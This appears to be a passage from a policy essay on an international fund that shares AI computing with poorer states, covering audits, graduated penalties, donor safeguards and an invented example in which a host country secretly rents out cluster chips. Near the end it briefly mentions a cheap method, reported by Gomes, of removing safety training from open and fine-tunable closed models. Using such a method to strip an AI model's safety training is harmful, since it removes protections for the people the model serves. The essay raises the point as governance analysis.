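Gomes would give the work to regional authorities under organisations such as the African Union or ASEAN, with groups of small states sharing technical staff. This would give recipients more control over the process, but it might also lead neighbours to excuse one another, especially if they all used the same cluster. Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* would have an international agency monitor national regulators. This would require fewer inspectors but would work badly where the national regulator has very few staff.

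A sensible compromise would be to have regional auditors establish the facts and a separate panel, chosen equally by donors and recipients, decide what those facts mean. The auditors should publish their findings, except for details that would make theft easier.

### Penalties and how to end them

A fund that starts with a warning for every kind of breach gives each member one free chance to cheat. The penalty should depend on what the member did as well as how often it did it. A hypothetical fund might use this scale:

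| Breach | Response | How access returns |
|---|---|---|
| Late or incomplete report | Technical help, and no new large jobs | The report arrives |
| Weak security | 60 days to fix it, while the fund moves sensitive models elsewhere | A new inspection finds the problem fixed |
| False records or a hidden job | Loss of the state's computing share for a year | Half returns after six months if the state cooperates and passes two audits |
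| Expelling auditors or seizing chips | No more chips or operating money | The state readmits auditors and returns the chips |

The first two responses could be automatic, so that officials don't have to decide whether to offend a friendly government. The others should require a decision by the panel and allow an appeal. In every case, services that patients or schools already use should continue.

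A state that loses access also needs to know exactly how to regain it. If the fund promises only to "review the situation", a government caught breaking a condition has little reason to cooperate, and donors can keep finding new reasons not to restore access.

### Protecting members from donors

Donors could misuse any system that lets them switch off a country's chips. Gomes cites a warning that even allies might avoid chips with a remote off-switch, and proposes protections. A government or company would need others' approval to restrict a member's chips, much as some nuclear weapons need more than one person to activate them. Every decision would go into a record that nobody could secretly change, and civil society groups could see the records and challenge decisions. Rules would expire unless members renewed them.

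The fund's founding agreement should also list the only grounds for suspension, which would not include a member's votes at the UN, choice of supplier or criticism of a donor. Donors should pay for each cluster in advance, so that a new government in one donor country can't stop the work by withholding next year's money. These rules would partly address Wiaterek and Snoeij's fear that the United States could use benefit sharing to reinforce its dominance.

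The conditions wouldn't bind the United States as an exporter. Washington could still refuse a licence for replacement chips, or cut off access to an American model as suddenly as it did in June 2026. *Reducing Global Imbalances in AI* (Bioni, Pigatto and colleagues, 2026) asks the G7 for enforceable guarantees of safe and durable access to compute, data, models and platforms. Until governments agree to such guarantees, a fund could keep spare chips and downloaded models as a backup.

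### A two-part fund with $3 billion

In this invented example, a fund has $3 billion to spend over five years. It puts $1 billion into basic skills, data and small-scale computing, with no governance conditions, because people shouldn't lose basic help over their government's policies. The other $2 billion pays for larger-scale computing, open only to states that accept security and reporting duties. Camelli and de Mooij (2026), in *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, suggest a UN framework with similar elements, including regional centres, shared compute and a voluntary trust fund.

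The first part gives each of the 92 vulnerable states about $10.9 million. Malawi, for example, spends $2 million on 64 chips for its health ministry, $3 million on collecting data in Chichewa and other local languages, and the rest on training people and keeping the machines running. It has to account for the money and secure the equipment, but it doesn't have to pass an AI law.

The second part funds five regional clusters at $375 million each. Half of each cluster's budget buys the equivalent of 6,000 H100s, and the other half pays for buildings, electricity, staff and security. Together, the five clusters would have about a tenth as many chips as the United States has agreed to let Qatar buy. The remaining $125 million pays for reporting offices and audits.

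Each cluster serves the country that hosts it and 15 others. Most members would be users rather than hosts, because few countries have suitable facilities. A 2024 study that Gomes cites found that only 39 countries hosted public cloud centres, and 30 of those offered AI chips. The host gets 20% of the computing time, which costs the fund $15 million a year. Each user state gets enough time to run 320 chips constantly, which costs $4 million a year.

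#### The low-income state

Malawi decides to join the second part because it wants to train a speech model for people who can't read. It must check who uses its share, report serious accidents within a week, and send a report every three months. It would have to register any data centre with 1,000 or more AI chips, but it has none. The fund pays $250,000 a year for a small office to do this work.

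In the second year, the office's only engineer leaves to work abroad and Malawi misses two reports. The fund sends an engineer from the regional group, and the speech project continues. Malawi can't start another large job until the reports arrive, which takes six weeks. If Malawi had decided the duties weren't worth the trouble, it could have left the second part and kept everything it received from the first.

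#### The data-centre host

The host is a middle-income country with cheap hydropower, and a state-owned company runs its cluster. The government has agreed to register its large data centres, meet a security standard, admit auditors at short notice, and report any training run above 10²⁴ operations.

In the third year, the company secretly rents 2,000 of the cluster's chips to an unknown customer for 30 days. It charges $6 per chip per hour and makes about $8.6 million. It tells the fund that the chips were out of service for repairs.

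Auditors notice that the cluster used as much electricity as usual, about 2 megawatts more than it should have with a third of its chips switched off. The excuse is also implausible. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 advanced chips in which operators replaced about 0.45% a year, or 27 chips in a cluster of this size. The auditors calculate that the customer could have done about 5.2 × 10²⁴ operations, more than it took to train DeepSeek-R1.

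The panel finds that the host falsified its records and suspends its share for a year. The 15 user states keep theirs. The host then names the customer and passes two audits, so it gets half its share back after six months. It has lost computing time worth $11.25 million.

Whether the penalty was enough to deter cheating depends on how likely the company thought it was to get caught. At 80%, its government's expected loss was $9 million, slightly more than the gain from cheating. At 50%, the expected loss was only about $5.6 million, so cheating would have paid. The fund could raise the penalty or, probably better, require someone outside the country to approve any job that uses more than 500 chips.

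Approval in advance matters because the customer has already copied the finished model, and a penalty cannot undo that. The audits would also have found nothing if the host's army had done the same work on 2,000 undeclared chips in an ordinary office building.

If the host had responded by expelling the auditors, the fund could have stopped paying for operations but might have lost 6,000 chips. The other four clusters would each have had to give up a fifth of their capacity to serve the 15 user states. Delivering the chips over three years, 2,000 at a time, would have reduced this risk.

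### Too much paperwork?

Small governments already struggle to follow AI policy. Camelli and de Mooij count 2,220 AI governance initiatives worldwide, and a fund with its own forms and definitions would add to their work. In the example, reporting offices in all 75 user states would cost about $94 million over five years, nearly 5% of the second part. That is affordable, but the governments would also need to find engineers who could otherwise work in their hospitals and universities.

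The fund could reduce the burden by accepting reports that a country has already written for someone else. Camelli and de Mooij propose common minimum standards for documents and a way for countries to recognise each other's rules. The fund should also pay for the office before the duties begin.

### Rules that go out of date

At the pace of algorithmic progress that Scher and colleagues cited, 37 chips could do three years after the fund began what 1,000 did at the start. If the fund lowered its registration threshold to match, it would have to register the 64 chips in Malawi's health ministry, but if it didn't, a laboratory could train a model that the rules were meant to cover without telling anyone.

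Avellar and Grunewald suggest that regulators could tie some thresholds to how much compute the world produces each year, to avoid checking too many customers. But world production is growing, so this would raise the threshold just as smaller systems became more capable. A fund probably can't keep the number of inspections manageable for long while still covering the same abilities.

The least bad option may be to put thresholds in an annex that a technical committee revises every year. Members would then be agreeing to duties that could grow after they signed, and that kind of growth caused lasting resentment in the nuclear system. A fair fund would give notice of each change, pay for the extra work it creates, and let a member leave without losing basic help.

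### Models that anyone can download

A state that refuses the terms, or loses access, can still download capable models. Mail & Guardian's *How Waico is democratising AI* (2026), an opinion piece, praises China for openly releasing models such as Qwen, Kimi and DeepSeek. While suspended, the host in the example could run any of them on its own chips, and the fund could not stop it or see what it was doing.

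Gomes argues that restricting open models may push people towards informal channels that nobody supervises. Closed models can also be tampered with. Gomes describes a cheap method of removing safety training that worked on both an open model and a closed one that customers could adjust.

A country that can download someone else's model and run it cheaply may still be unable to train its own, so the fund's larger clusters still have value. But downloads limit what the fund can ask for in return. Access to 6,000 chips may persuade a government to secure and report on those chips, but it gives the fund very little control over models the government already has.
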